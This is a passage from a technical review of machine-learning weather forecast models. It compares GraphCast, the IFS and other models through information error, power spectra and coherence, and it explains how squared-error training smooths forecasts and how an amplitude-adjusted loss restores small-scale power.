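Vonich and Hakim also found that GraphCast's activity recovered after about day 15 and became too high after days 25 to 30, which they suspect reflects a known instability in the model. Activity is therefore limited as a measure, because a forecast can have realistic activity when false features have replaced the ones it lost.

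### GraphCast and the IFS

Bonavita and Geer then compared GraphCast with ECMWF's operational forecasts from March 2024 to February 2025. For Z500, GraphCast had the lower RMSE in the tropics and in the extratropics of both hemispheres. Its activity decreased with lead time but remained realistic. It also had an advantage of about 12 hours in information error, meaning that its forecasts were about as good as ECMWF's forecasts with a lead time 12 hours shorter.

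At the surface, by contrast, ECMWF's forecasts had a similar or lower information error than GraphCast's for 2 m temperature, 10 m wind and sea-level pressure. Bonavita and Geer conclude that GraphCast's lower activity accounts for a significant part of its surface advantage in RMSE and ACC, and that ECMWF's forecasts are at least as good at distinguishing one outcome from another. Whether these conclusions follow depends on what the information error measures, which their ensemble-mean results help to show.

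### Does the control contain more information than the ensemble mean?

For Z500 forecasts ten days ahead in the northern extratropics, Bonavita and Geer calculated an information value of 626 m²/s² for the control and 549 m²/s² for the ensemble mean. The information value, r times A_f, is the length of the forecast arrow's projection onto the observed arrow. They conclude that the control has significantly higher fundamental skill, even though the ensemble mean has a higher ACC and a lower RMSE.

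Feng and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion from the US ensemble's forecasts for the winter of 2017–18. Compared with the control, both the members and their mean lost about 18 hours of information. They argue that averaging members that are all worse than the control can't create new information about the weather, so any rational user would benefit more from the control than from the ensemble.

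The comparison is unfair to the ensemble mean because Bonavita and Geer's measure of information increases with amplitude. With an observed activity of 1, a forecast with realistic activity has an information value equal to its ACC, while an optimally damped forecast's value is the square of its ACC. A forecast with an ACC of 0.6 therefore scores 0.60 before damping and 0.36 after. They found that the ensemble mean had almost exactly the activity that minimises the error for its ACC, and that the control was much more active.

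The published figures allow a rough correction. An information value of 626 and an ACC of 0.6 imply a control activity of about 1,040 m²/s². If the observed activity was the same, the ensemble mean's ACC was the square root of 549/1,040, or 0.73, which agrees with the reported value of above 0.7.

| Comparison | Control | Ensemble mean |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 626 | 549 |
| Both with realistic activity | 626 | About 760 |
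| Both optimally damped | About 380 | 549 |

The ensemble mean has more information than the control whenever both forecasts receive the same treatment. Multiplying the ensemble mean's anomalies by any number above 1.14 reverses the published ranking. If the multiplication gave it realistic activity, the ensemble mean would also have less noise than the control, so its RMSE would still be lower than the control's, though higher than before the multiplication.

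This result conflicts with the claim that information error measures a forecast's basic ability to distinguish outcomes. Bonavita and Geer (2026), in *Separating the signal from the noise*, repeat that post-processing can't improve this ability. But even multiplying a forecast by a constant, a very simple form of post-processing, changes the information error. Feng and colleagues note that Information and the squared correlation are interchangeable only for forecasts with the same anomaly variance, which the control and the ensemble mean don't have.

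Both studies also found that the ensemble mean has about the same information as its members. The information value is a sum of forecast anomalies multiplied by fixed observed values, so the ensemble mean's value must equal the average of its members' values, however much averaging improves the pattern.

Suppose the observed temperature anomalies at two places are +5 and 0 °C. One ensemble member forecasts +3 and +4 °C, and another forecasts +3 and −4 °C. Each has an ACC of 0.6, calculated without subtracting the averages. Their mean, +3 and 0 °C, has an ACC of 1 and would be a perfect forecast if multiplied by 5/3. All three forecasts still have the same information error, because each captures three fifths of the observed anomaly.

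Averaging the ensemble members partly cancels their errors, so the argument that averaging can't create information is wrong. The benefit takes time to appear because the ensemble mean is almost the same as the control forecast at first.

The comparison between the control and individual members is more reliable because their activity is similar. For Z500 in the northern extratropics, the control's information error was about 18 to 24 hours better than that of individual members at lead times of five to ten days. Perturbing the initial conditions makes each member worse than the control, but this difference had disappeared by day 15. These results don't imply that a user should prefer the control to the ensemble mean.

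### What this means for the surface forecasts

Smoothing can't explain why GraphCast had the lower information error for Z500. Uniform damping raises the information error of a forecast that isn't too active, and removing unpredictable features leaves that error unchanged on average. Since GraphCast's activity was decreasing, the 12-hour figure may even understate its advantage.

The surface result is much weaker evidence in favour of the IFS. Suppose model A has an ACC of 0.80 and realistic activity, while model B has an ACC of 0.85 and an activity of 0.85. Model A has the lower information error, 0.20 against 0.28. Multiplying B's anomalies by 1/0.85 gives it realistic activity and lowers its information error to 0.15, below A's. GraphCast's surface anomalies could likewise be too weak but have a more accurate pattern than the IFS's.

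GraphCast may instead have a higher ACC at the surface because it removes unpredictable features, as an ensemble mean does, and the IFS may predict the remaining features equally well. Comparing the models at equal activity would correct for uniform damping but not for this selective removal. Using ECMWF's own operational analysis as the truth may also have helped the IFS.

Comparing the models separately at each spatial scale would be more informative, because removing small features could not then improve the result for large ones. In *Leveraging scale dependent accuracy measures for a fair comparison*, Seegebrecht, Wahl and colleagues (2026) derive information error and noise error for individual scales and apply them to several data-driven and physics-based models. They consider the first results promising. Information error at a single scale still depends on amplitude, so the comparison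 also needs the correlation at that scale, known as coherence.

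## What power spectra show about smoothing

A power spectrum shows how much of a map's variance comes from features of each size, so it can reveal which features a smooth forecast has lost. Forecast activity, by contrast, combines all sizes into one number dominated by large weather systems. Coherence shows how well the forecast places features of each size.

### Splitting a global map into waves

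Meteorologists describe a global map x as a sum of spherical harmonics, which are fixed wave patterns covering the whole globe:

$$x=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\;\sum_{l=-k}^{k}\alpha(k,l)\,Y_k^l$$

Here Y is a pattern and α is its coefficient, a complex number that gives the pattern's strength and its position in longitude. The total wavenumber k sets the scale, and l counts the waves around a circle of latitude. The pattern with k = 0 is the global average, and the three patterns with k = 1 each contrast one half of the globe with the other. Each k has 2k + 1 patterns, with different orientations but the same scale. Their wavelength is roughly the Earth's circumference divided by k, or 40,000/k km, so wavenumber 32 corresponds to 1,250 km and wavenumber 100 to 400 km. A quarter-degree grid can represent waves up to about wavenumber 720, or 55 km, which is two grid spacings at the equator.

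The power spectrum P(k) adds up the squared sizes of all the coefficients with the same k. Comparing a forecast f with the analysis o then takes two more quantities, the amplitude ratio R and the coherence C:

$$P(k)=\sum_l|\alpha(k,l)|^2,\qquad R(k)=\sqrt{\frac{P_f(k)}{P_o(k)}},\qquad C(k)=\frac{\sum_l \mathrm{Re}\left[\alpha_f(k,l)\,\alpha_o^*(k,l)\right]}{\sqrt{P_f(k)\,P_o(k)}}$$

The star denotes the complex conjugate and Re the real part. At a single scale, the amplitude ratio is the equivalent of relative forecast activity, and coherence is a correlation.

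Suppose a scale had only two patterns, with coefficients of 4 and 3 in the analysis and 3 and 0 in the forecast. The powers are 25 and 9, so the amplitude ratio is 3/5, or 0.6, which means the forecast is too weak at this scale. The coherence is 12/(3 × 5), or 0.8, which means most of what the forecast contains is in the right place.

The coherence defined above uses the real part of the complex sum, which the formula for squared error requires. *A Diffusion-Based Framework for High-Resolution Precipitation Forecasting over CONUS* (2025) uses the magnitude of the sum instead. Its coherence can still be 1 when a forecast puts every wave of some length a quarter of a wavelength too far east, an error that gives 0 under the definition above.

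### The best amplitude at each scale

Subich and colleagues write the MSE as a sum over wavenumbers:

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\sum_k\left[P_f(k)+P_o(k)-2\,C(k)\sqrt{P_f(k)\,P_o(k)}\right]$$

This is the formula for activity and ACC again, applied separately to each scale. Completing the square gives

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\sum_k P_o(k)\left[(R(k)-C(k))^2+1-C(k)^2\right]$$

At a given coherence, the error at each scale is lowest when the amplitude ratio equals the coherence. In the two-pattern example, the error is 1² + 3² = 10. Multiplying the forecast by 4/3 raises the amplitude ratio from 0.6 to 0.8 and lowers the error to its minimum of 9.

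The next table gives the error at one scale as a fraction of the real atmosphere's power there.

| Coherence and best amplitude ratio | Power kept | Error with realistic amplitude | Error with best amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.866 | 75% | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 0.707 | 50% | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 9% | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 0% | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Small features are harder to predict than large ones, especially several days ahead, so a forecast that minimises squared error damps them most. Data-driven models damp them by close to the amount that minimises this error. Subich and colleagues tracked waves of about 400 km in T850 as a coarse version of GraphCast trained, and the model's amplitude ratio stayed close to its coherence after a brief initial adjustment.

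### How much power data-driven models lose

Subich and colleagues compared GraphCast's forecasts for 2022 with ECMWF's operational analyses, combining all variables and levels. GraphCast smoothed small features significantly even in its first six-hour step, and the smoothing increased with lead time. By day five, it had lost 25% of its power at wavenumber 32, a wavelength of about 1,250 km, or about 45 spacings on its 28 km grid. If GraphCast damps waves by the amount that minimizes mean squared error, its coherence there is about 0.87. Much of this smoothing affects official scores, because WMO's 1.5° grid removes only waves shorter than about 330 km.

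Such a loss would barely change forecast activity. According to Garg and colleagues, the atmosphere's kinetic energy falls in proportion to k⁻³ at large scales and k⁻⁵ᐟ³ at smaller ones, with the change at around wavenumber 50 in ERA5. If these laws hold from wavenumber 5 upwards, waves shorter than 1,250 km have only about 3% of the energy, and removing all of them from a forecast would reduce its activity by less than 2%. The steep slope also means that the vertical axis of a spectrum plot has to cover several orders of magnitude. Subich and colleagues warn that even large differences between models can look small on such a plot, so the ratio of forecast power to analysed power is easier to read.

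ECMWF examines power spectra before it adds an outside model to its public charts. Ben Bouallègue compared Z500 spectra at days 2 and 6 and found that FuXi and Aurora tended to lose small-scale energy as lead time increased. The other models lost less, except the small version of NVIDIA's FourCastNet v2, which gained small-scale energy, an unphysical result. Aurora lost energy even though it ran on a 0.1° grid and the other models on a 0.25° grid, so a finer grid does not guarantee a sharper forecast.

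Results for Aurora differ between studies. *MAUSAM* (2025), which assessed data-driven models during the South Asian monsoon, found that Aurora had far too little power in large weather systems at days 7 and 10 but too much at finer scales. ECMWF's spectra covered only Z500, which has very little fine detail, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. *MAUSAM* also found that Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and AIFS had too little power at all scales at 500 and 850 hPa. GenCast, an ensemble model from Google DeepMind, closely matched ERA5 at the surface, but higher in the atmosphere it showed some build-up of power near the grid scale.

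### The comparison of ten models

Garg and colleagues ran ten data-driven models from the same ERA5 starting conditions on 30 dates across all four seasons. Seven were trained to minimise squared error. The other three were Atlas, FourCastNet 3 and AIFS-ENS, the ensemble version of AIFS. At day 1, the Z500 spectra stayed close to ERA5 out to about wavenumber 150. By day 5, power fell below half the ERA5 value at about wavenumber 80 (500 km), and by day 15 it did so at about wavenumber 30 (1,300 km).

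They summarised the spectra of the westerly wind at 500 hPa with two numbers. The Spectral Fidelity Index (SFI) starts from the logarithm of the ratio of forecast power to ERA5 power:

$$\mathrm{SFI}=1-\tfrac12\,\overline{\left|\log_{10}\frac{P_f(k)}{P_o(k)}\right|}$$

The bar is an average over wavenumbers 1 to 200. A perfect spectrum scores 1, and one that is wrong by a factor of ten at every wavenumber scores 0.5. The other number is effective resolution, defined here as the highest wavenumber, up to 300, where the forecast has at least half the power of ERA5. The table converts both to more familiar quantities for day 5. SFNO is the second generation of FourCastNet.

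| Model | SFI | Typical error in power | Effective resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3 | 0.977 | Factor of 1.1 | 130 km |
| AIFS-ENS | 0.946 | 1.3 | 140 km |
| Atlas | 0.938 | 1.3 | 130 km |
| Aurora | 0.798 | 2.5 | 140 km |
| FuXi | 0.693 | 4.1 | 130 km |
| SFNO | 0.679 | 4.4 | 730 km |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.663 | 4.7 | 140 km |
| GraphCast | 0.615 | 5.9 | 150 km |
| AIFS | 0.592 | 6.5 | 360 km |
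| FengWu | 0.341 | 21 | 2,700 km |

The three models not trained to minimise squared error have the most accurate spectra. Atlas has slightly too much power at small scales, and the excess grows with lead time.

The effective resolutions are much less reliable. GraphCast's is 150 km here, compared with 1,250 km in the study by Subich and colleagues. The two studies used different thresholds and variables, but much of the gap probably comes from using the highest wavenumber that passes the threshold. A forecast can fall below half the correct power at 500 km, recover at 150 km because of noise, and still be assigned an effective resolution of 150 km. GraphCast's SFI supports this explanation, because it would have been at least 0.85 if the forecast's power had stayed between half and twice the correct value at every wavenumber.

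The same definition may explain an apparent inconsistency in Garg and colleagues' results. They report that power in Z500 falls below half near wavenumber 80 at day 5, yet they give AIFS and SFNO full effective resolution for Z500 at that lead time. They acknowledge that the measure ignores excess power. At day 15, FengWu had the best possible effective resolution, 130 km, even though its power was wrong by a factor of about 70 on average.

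Garg and colleagues' spectra are also approximate, because they come from a Fourier transform of the latitude-longitude grid instead of spherical harmonics. A wave that fits 100 times around the equator is 400 km long, but one that fits 100 times around the 60° latitude circle is only 200 km long. Garg and colleagues argue that the error cancels when they divide the forecast spectrum by the ERA5 spectrum. The cancellation is probably incomplete, because the same wavenumber can combine scales that a model preserves well with scales that it damps. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) avoids this problem for east-west waves by converting wavenumbers to wavelengths at each latitude before averaging.

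### Small scales in physics-based models

Physics-based models also have too little variability at the smallest scales on their grids. Subich and colleagues say this is because a grid only allows approximate solutions to the equations, modellers add artificial damping to keep the calculation stable, and processes such as turbulence are too small to represent directly. Like GraphCast, these models therefore have an effective resolution coarser than their grid spacing.

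In a physics-based model, large weather systems keep producing fronts and other small features while damping removes the smallest ones, so the spectrum can settle into a balance. GraphCast's smoothing, by contrast, spreads to larger scales as the forecast becomes less certain. *WP-MIP* (2026), which compared physics-based, data-driven and hybrid models, examined kinetic energy about 10 km up at day 10. The spectra of the physics-based forecasts generally still followed the expected k⁻³ slope and tailed off only near the models' effective resolution.

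Data-driven models varied much more in the same comparison. The model from DWD, the German weather service, was the most active across a broad range of scales, partly because its grid spacing was half that of the others. The China Meteorological Administration's model resembled an ensemble mean. Some of the hybrid systems, which nudge a physics-based model towards the large-scale pattern of a data-driven forecast, lost energy near the smallest scale they nudged.

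The ERA5 reference is not perfectly sharp either, because it comes from a physics-based model that represents waves only up to wavenumber 639, or about 63 km, and whose damping weakens some longer waves too. An amplitude ratio of 1 therefore means that a forecast is as sharp as the analysis, which may still be smoother than the real atmosphere. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) reports that the model's ensemble members reproduce the ERA5 spectrum, including the cutoff at wavenumber 639. This match shows that the model learned its training data well, but the cutoff comes from ERA5 and not from the weather. A physics-based model with a finer grid could have more power than ERA5 at small scales and be more realistic.

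### A perfect spectrum with no skill

A forecast can have a perfect power spectrum and still be worthless. For example, one could be constructed from the analysis used to verify it by keeping the size of every spectral coefficient and choosing each phase at random. Its amplitude ratio would be exactly 1 at every scale, but its highs and lows would be in arbitrary places, so its expected coherence would be zero. Its RMSE would be 41% higher than that of a forecast with no waves, as it is for any uncorrelated forecast of realistic strength.

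The scrambled map wouldn't look like weather. A front is narrow because waves of many lengths rise and fall together there, and random phases destroy that alignment without changing the power. A real weather map from the same week in another year would have fronts and a nearly correct spectrum, but it would be no better as a forecast than the scrambled map.

Lost power is also easy to restore after the model has run. Multiplying all the waves of a given length by the same factor can correct a smooth forecast's spectrum, but it doesn't change the waves' coherence with the analysis. Realistic small-scale power is therefore evidence of skill only if it is coherent with the analysis.

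Pereira and colleagues apply this test to Z500 forecasts from their own data-driven model, PARADIS. PARADIS kept more small-scale power than GraphCast or Aurora, particularly at long lead times. Its small-scale coherence was also higher, so the extra features were partly in the right places. Pangu-Weather came closer to PARADIS in amplitude but tended to have lower coherence.

However, higher coherence at small scales doesn't make a forecast more accurate overall. In 2022, the RMSE of 10-day Z500 forecasts was 673 m²/s² for Aurora and 754 m²/s² for PARADIS. Most of the variance of Z500 is at large scales, so those scales largely determine the RMSE. Aurora may have predicted them better, damped them more, or both.

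Coherence has the same bias as the ACC, because averaging an ensemble raises coherence even within a single scale. A smooth model may therefore have higher coherence than a sharp one only because its forecast is closer to an ensemble average. The result for PARADIS is more convincing because PARADIS had higher coherence than GraphCast and Aurora despite smoothing less.

A smooth model with higher coherence than a sharp one may therefore only be better at predicting the average of the possible outcomes. The result for PARADIS is more convincing because the model had higher coherence than GraphCast and Aurora despite smoothing less.

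### Thresholds, terrain and local defects

The threshold that defines effective resolution is a convention. Subich and colleagues chose a 25% loss of power "somewhat arbitrarily", and Garg and colleagues used 50%. For a model that damps each scale ideally, these thresholds correspond to coherences of 0.87 and 0.71. For such a model, effective resolution measures how well it can predict small features, and it gets coarser as lead time increases even though the grid stays the same.

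The exact threshold matters little when power falls steadily towards smaller scales, as it does in GraphCast, but a great deal when the spectrum dips and recovers. Subich and colleagues found such a dip after retraining GraphCast with a modified loss, so they switched to a limit based on noise. The retrained model had too much power beyond about wavenumber 250, which gave it an effective resolution of 160 km. The change from 1,250 to 160 km is a large improvement, but the two figures measure different faults. Subich and colleagues recommend always asking "effective at what?" Other researchers, for example, define effective resolution by how accurately a model moves waves.

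Terrain can hide smoothing in 2 m temperature. Mountains are colder than valleys on almost every map, and the models receive the terrain height as a fixed input. Subich and colleagues found very little smoothing in the spectrum of 2 m temperature for any version of GraphCast and attribute this to terrain.

Suppose terrain accounts for 80% of the small-scale variance in temperature. A forecast that reproduced the terrain pattern but no small-scale weather would keep 80% of the small-scale power and pass the 25% test. Its coherence would be 0.89, so it would pass the second check too. Using the spectrum of the anomalies would remove most of the terrain pattern, because climatology includes it.

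A global spectrum can also hide local faults, because each harmonic covers the whole globe. If a model had half the correct power over one hemisphere and one and a half times the correct power over the other, the global power could still be right. Calculating spectra for a smaller area partly solves this. *FourCastNet 3* includes spectra along the 60° N circle, where GraphCast and the hybrid model NeuralGCM became increasingly blurred with lead time. These spectra still average the Atlantic with Siberia, so they can't show whether a model is smooth over only one of them.

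### Reducing a spectrum to one number

Summarizing a spectrum in a single number makes models easier to compare, but it discards the scale at which the power is wrong, the direction of the error, or both. Agrawal and colleagues measured blurriness for Storm Darcy with a log spectral distance. They averaged the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and analysis spectra, then divided by the difference that a standard Gaussian blur would produce. The result is positive when the forecast is blurrier than the analysis and negative when it is sharper. Because the differences have signs, too much power at one scale can cancel too little at another.

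SFI uses absolute differences, so errors cannot cancel, but it doesn't distinguish a smooth forecast from a noisy one. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* uses a similar score for surface temperature, but with steps spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale of wavelength. SFI gives every wavenumber from 1 to 200 equal weight, so waves of 2,000 km or longer make up only 10% of the score. With logarithmic steps over the same range, they would make up more than half. SFI's equal weighting may explain why GraphCast's score fell only from 0.632 at day 3 to 0.599 at day 15, since the smallest waves were probably already weak by day 3.

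Du and colleagues use the power at a single wavelength of 500 km, S₅₀₀, to define a blur score:

$$\text{Blur score}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{S_{500}}}$$

They chose 500 km, which they call "somewhat arbitrary", to capture features about the size of a hurricane without letting small artefacts dominate. The score covers only that scale and doesn't compare the forecast with the real atmosphere, so a model with too much power at 500 km gets a better score than one with the right amount.

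The table uses invented numbers to compare simplified versions of the three measures, based only on the power at 2,000, 500 and 200 km. A perfect spectrum scores 0 on the two log distances. The table gives the blur score relative to the analysis, so a perfect blur score is 1.

| Forecast | Power relative to the analysis | Signed log distance | Absolute log distance | Relative blur score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
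| Smooth | 1, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 1.41 |
| Smooth at 500 km, noisy at 200 km | 1, 0.5, 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| Smooth at 200 km only | 1, 1, 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Random phases | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The signed distance misses the fault in the second forecast, and the blur score misses the one in the third. All three measures give the random map a perfect score because none of them uses coherence.

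Du and colleagues partly make up for this by plotting the blur score against RMSE, which would make a random map easy to spot. The plot includes a curve for ECMWF's ensemble, from a single member to the mean of all 51, that shows how much averaging can reduce RMSE at each level of blur. For some variables and lead times, their model had a lower RMSE and a lower blur score than the full ensemble mean. Averaging alone is unlikely to explain those results, although excess power at 500 km could have made the model look sharper than it was.

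## Training forecast models on squared error

Weather centres use RMSE to score physics-based models, but not to fit them. Developers may keep a change because it lowers RMSE, which somewhat favours smoother versions. But the model's equations keep producing fronts and storms even when they are unpredictable. Rasp and colleagues found that the power spectrum of HRES stays almost constant with lead time.

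Training sets the parameters of a data-driven model, such as the 63 million in PARADIS. A computer feeds the network a past state of the atmosphere, compares the prediction with the analysis for six hours later, and calculates a loss from the difference. It then changes every parameter slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats the process hundreds of thousands of times. If the loss is the MSE, training moves the model's predictions towards the conditional mean.

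This happens even though ERA5 contains only one outcome for each past state. Many past states look alike to the network but led to different weather. The network has to give nearly the same forecast for all of them, and the average of their outcomes has the lowest MSE.

### Damping comes before prediction

Subich and colleagues tracked a 1° version of GraphCast during training. The amplitude ratio of its 400 km temperature waves fell early, then gradually made a partial recovery as the model's coherence improved. They conclude that data-driven models learn to smooth small scales faster than they learn to predict them.

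This is probably because a simple way for a model to lower its error at once is to weaken a misplaced wave, while putting the wave in the right place requires learning how weather moves. A model with too little training may therefore produce smoother forecasts than the weather's predictability requires.

Garg and colleagues argue that the squared-error loss causes most of the missing power that other researchers have blamed on particular network designs. PARADIS, whose network moves features along learned wind paths, produces sharper forecasts than GraphCast, but this isn't clear evidence against their argument because Pereira and colleagues also changed the loss. Their loss treats large errors like squared error and small ones like absolute error, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the network from that of the loss.

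### Training over several steps

Most global models forecast several days ahead by using each prediction as the input for the next step. Single-step training doesn't include inputs that contain the model's own errors, so developers usually add multi-step training, in which the model runs for several steps and the loss includes the error at each one. GraphCast's training ends with runs of 12 six-hour steps, or 72 hours.

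Multi-step training increases smoothing because the position of a feature is less certain at 72 hours than at six. Suppose that each six-hour step adds an independent, normally distributed error of about 11 km to the position of a 400 km wave. The amplitude that minimizes expected MSE is 98.5% of the real one after one step, 83% after 12 steps (72 hours) and 54% after ten days. Minimizing a single-step loss therefore weakens the wave very little, but minimizing a 72-hour loss weakens it considerably.

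Smoothing can also build up when a model is trained only on single steps. In the example, losing 1.5% of the amplitude at each of 12 steps also leaves 83%. *GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space* (Kimpara, Bagheri and colleagues, 2026) describes cloud-forecasting models trained only on single ten-minute steps. One hour ahead, the main model's spectrum was comparable to that of a physics-based model at scales above 20 km. By three hours, it had lost significant power at scales below 100 km.

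The total loss of power depends on more than the loss per step, because large weather systems keep producing new small features. Single-step training does little to suppress these features, whereas multi-step training penalises them if they appear in the wrong place. As Subich and colleagues lengthened the forecasts used to train their 1° model from 6 to 72 hours, smoothing increased at the longer lead times.

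Avoiding multi-step training can make forecasts unstable or noisy. Kochkov and colleagues trained a coarse version of NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based core with a neural network, on forecasts of up to 12 hours instead of three days. It had a higher RMSE and was much less stable, and its error rose sharply after day 13. A version trained on one-hour forecasts became unstable within a few days. A simpler version of Kimpara and colleagues' cloud model added false features at scales of about 50 km. They write that multi-step training would reduce this noise but increase smoothing, and they decided against it because they wanted to forecast fast-changing clouds.

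### The lead times included in the loss

Selz, Bruinsma and colleagues (2025), in *On the effective resolution of AI weather models*, give the general result that an ideal, perfectly trained model follows the mean of the possible outcomes over the lead times in its loss. Their poster, *On the effective resolution of deterministic AI weather models*, explains that such a model predicts the average of all the states that could follow the present one, and that waves with unpredictable positions cancel in that average. The description of the study's data, *On the effective resolution of AI weather prediction models* (2026), adds that the model follows the mean only approximately.

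If a model's loss covers only three days, the result doesn't imply that its day-ten forecast will be the day-ten mean. This is consistent with WeatherBench 2, in which Rasp and colleagues found that the spectra of most data-driven models stopped changing after about three days, while the ensemble mean kept getting smoother and had a lower RMSE at longer lead times. The result may also explain why FuXi's activity dropped when it switched networks at day 5.

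Real models are not perfectly trained, so the training interval doesn't fully determine how smooth their forecasts are. PARADIS and GraphCast both trained on runs of up to 72 hours, yet PARADIS keeps more small-scale power. For Z500 in 2020, PARADIS had a lower RMSE than GraphCast at day 3 (119 against 126 m²/s²) but a higher one at day 10 (748 against 734 m²/s²). *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) notes that the length of each step, multi-step training and filtering all interact with how forecast errors grow at different scales.

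### A loss that separates amplitude from coherence

Subich and colleagues changed the loss so that a model gains nothing by weakening features it can't place. They began by splitting the MSE at each wavenumber k into an amplitude error and an error due to imperfect coherence:

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\sum_k\left[\left(\sqrt{P_f}-\sqrt{P_o}\right)^2+2\sqrt{P_fP_o}\,(1-C)\right]$$

P_f and P_o are the power of the forecast and the analysis at that wavenumber, and C is their coherence. The second term contains the forecast's power, so a weaker forecast has a smaller penalty for misplaced features. The adjusted loss, AMSE, removes this advantage:

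$$\mathrm{AMSE}=\sum_k\left[\left(\sqrt{P_f}-\sqrt{P_o}\right)^2+2\max(P_f,P_o)\,(1-C)\right]$$

When the forecast is too weak, the analysis has the larger power, so weakening the forecast further increases the first term and leaves the second unchanged. When the forecast is too strong, both terms increase with its power. The best amplitude is therefore always that of the analysis, as the next table shows for a coherence of 0.6 and an observed power of 1.

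| Amplitude ratio | MSE | AMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 1.16 |
| 0.6 | **0.64** | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | **0.80** |
| 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.19 |

AMSE is zero only for a perfect forecast, and developers can substitute it for MSE without choosing any extra settings.

The forecast that minimises AMSE is roughly the conditional mean with the waves at each scale amplified to their normal strength. This is because the loss rewards high coherence, and no forecast has higher expected coherence than the conditional mean. The amplified mean is still not one possible state of the atmosphere. If 60% of the variance at some scale is predictable, the squared error at that scale is 0.40 times the observed variance for the conditional mean, 0.45 times for the amplified mean and 0.80 times for a realistic single forecast.

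Subich and colleagues' maps of winter storm Eunice, forecast three and a half days ahead, fit this description. With the large scales filtered out, the original and retrained models showed very similar structures, but those of the retrained model were stronger. AMSE also constrains only the global power at each scale, so a model could still be too smooth where the weather is hard to predict and too active elsewhere.

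In an appendix, Subich and colleagues consider a loss based on maximum likelihood, which would be lowest when the forecast variability makes the analysis most probable. They report that the best amplitude ratio would reach a minimum of about 0.66, at a correlation near 0.4. Their derivation omits a factor of one half in front of a logarithm. Restoring it raises the minimum to 0.87, at a correlation near 0.6, so this loss would cause even less smoothing than they state. They consider the loss impractical because the formula breaks down as the correlation approaches 1.

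### Retraining GraphCast

Subich and colleagues continued training the published quarter-degree GraphCast on ECMWF's operational analyses for 2016 to 2021. The first stage used 25,000 batches of eight single-step forecasts. Four shorter stages then extended the forecasts to 12, 24, 48 and 72 hours. The work took 26.2 GPU-days (days of computing on one graphics processor), whereas training a model of similar size from scratch takes about a GPU-year.

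To check that the loss caused the change in effective resolution from 1,250 to 160 km, Subich and colleagues repeated the training schedule with ordinary MSE and with mean absolute error. Both models remained too smooth, though the one trained on absolute error had moderately sharper features between about 250 and 1,250 km.

AMSE penalises the excess small-scale power that sets the 160 km limit, but only during the 72 hours of each training run, so it can't directly prevent noise from building up later. After the single-step stage alone, the noise was much worse, beginning at about 450 km, and coherence in longer forecasts was lower at all scales. Multi-step training reduced the noise but brought back a little smoothing at intermediate scales. Subich and colleagues suspect this is because each forecast also has to be a good starting point for the next step, which the loss doesn't measure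 directly.

They tested whether the restored features were useful by combining nine forecasts started 12 hours apart into a lagged ensemble and calculating its CRPS. The table shows the CRPS at a lead time of five days; lower is better.

| Version of GraphCast | Z500 (m²/s²) | T850 (K) | Humidity at 700 hPa (g/kg) | Eastward wind at 850 hPa (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.3 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 1.340 |
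| Retrained on MSE | 82.1 | 0.664 | 0.526 | 1.335 |
| Retrained on absolute error | 80.6 | 0.654 | **0.499** | **1.313** |
| Retrained on AMSE, single steps only | 94.7 | 0.721 | 0.558 | 1.485 |
| Retrained on AMSE, all stages | **80.5** | **0.653** | 0.510 | 1.341 |

Much of the improvement came from the extra training. The AMSE model's CRPS for Z500 was 4.6% lower than the original's, but retraining on ordinary MSE alone lowered it by 2.6%. Training on absolute error did about as well as AMSE for Z500 and T850, and better for humidity and wind. For precipitation, AMSE made the CRPS worse at short lead times. Subich and colleagues explain that rain is patchy and never negative, so splitting it into waves is less natural.

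The benefit for tropical cyclones is clearer. In forecasts started between 20 June and 19 September 2022, the original GraphCast made cyclones too weak, and this bias grew with lead time. The AMSE model kept them about as strong as in ECMWF's analyses, where cyclones are also weaker than observed. In a five-day forecast of Hurricane Ian, both models placed the storm within about 125 km of its analysed position, but the original made it unrealistically weak.

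The two models had equivalent average errors in cyclone position. Winds at scales of thousands of kilometres steer a cyclone, and GraphCast hardly smooths those scales. A cyclone's intensity depends on much smaller features. Retraining therefore made the predicted storms stronger without improving the forecasts of their position.

### The cost in RMSE

The appendices of the GraphCast study give RMSE only for the mean of the lagged ensemble of nine forecasts. That RMSE changed little overall, and at long lead times the AMSE model began to do better than the original. Averaging removes much of the penalty for misplaced features, so these results don't show how much the RMSE of a single forecast increased.

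Reversing the earlier damping calculation gives an estimate of how much RMSE rises when a wave is restored from the amplitude that minimizes RMSE to a realistic one. If coherence stays the same, RMSE at that scale rises by 1% at a coherence of 0.95, 5% at 0.8 and 12% at 0.6. Better predictions could offset some of this increase.

*FastNet* (2025) reports that fine-tuning its own data-driven model with the loss of Subich and colleagues, rather than ordinary MSE, made the spectra much more realistic and the RMSE only a few percent higher. The evaluation used the 1.5° grid, and the increase in RMSE would probably be larger on a finer grid for variables with a lot of fine detail.

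Subich and colleagues suggested that regional models could use wavelets, which are short, localised waves, because spherical harmonics require a global grid. *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models* (2026) tests a wavelet loss on machine-learning weather prediction (MLWP) models with a grid spacing of a few kilometres or less. The wavelet loss restored much of the missing power in surface variables at 6, 24 and 72 hours. In comparisons with surface observations, the MSE-trained model generally kept a small advantage in RMSE at individual points, but the wavelet-trained model generally had the better CRPS when the comparison allowed for small position errors, especially for wind.

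Switching to a loss that produces realistic storms can raise RMSE by a few percent. That increase is small relative to the benefit, but it can put a model below a smoother competitor in an RMSE ranking even when the model is no worse.

### The losses used for NeuralGCM

Kochkov and colleagues had earlier used a different method for the deterministic version of NeuralGCM. They combined three kinds of loss:

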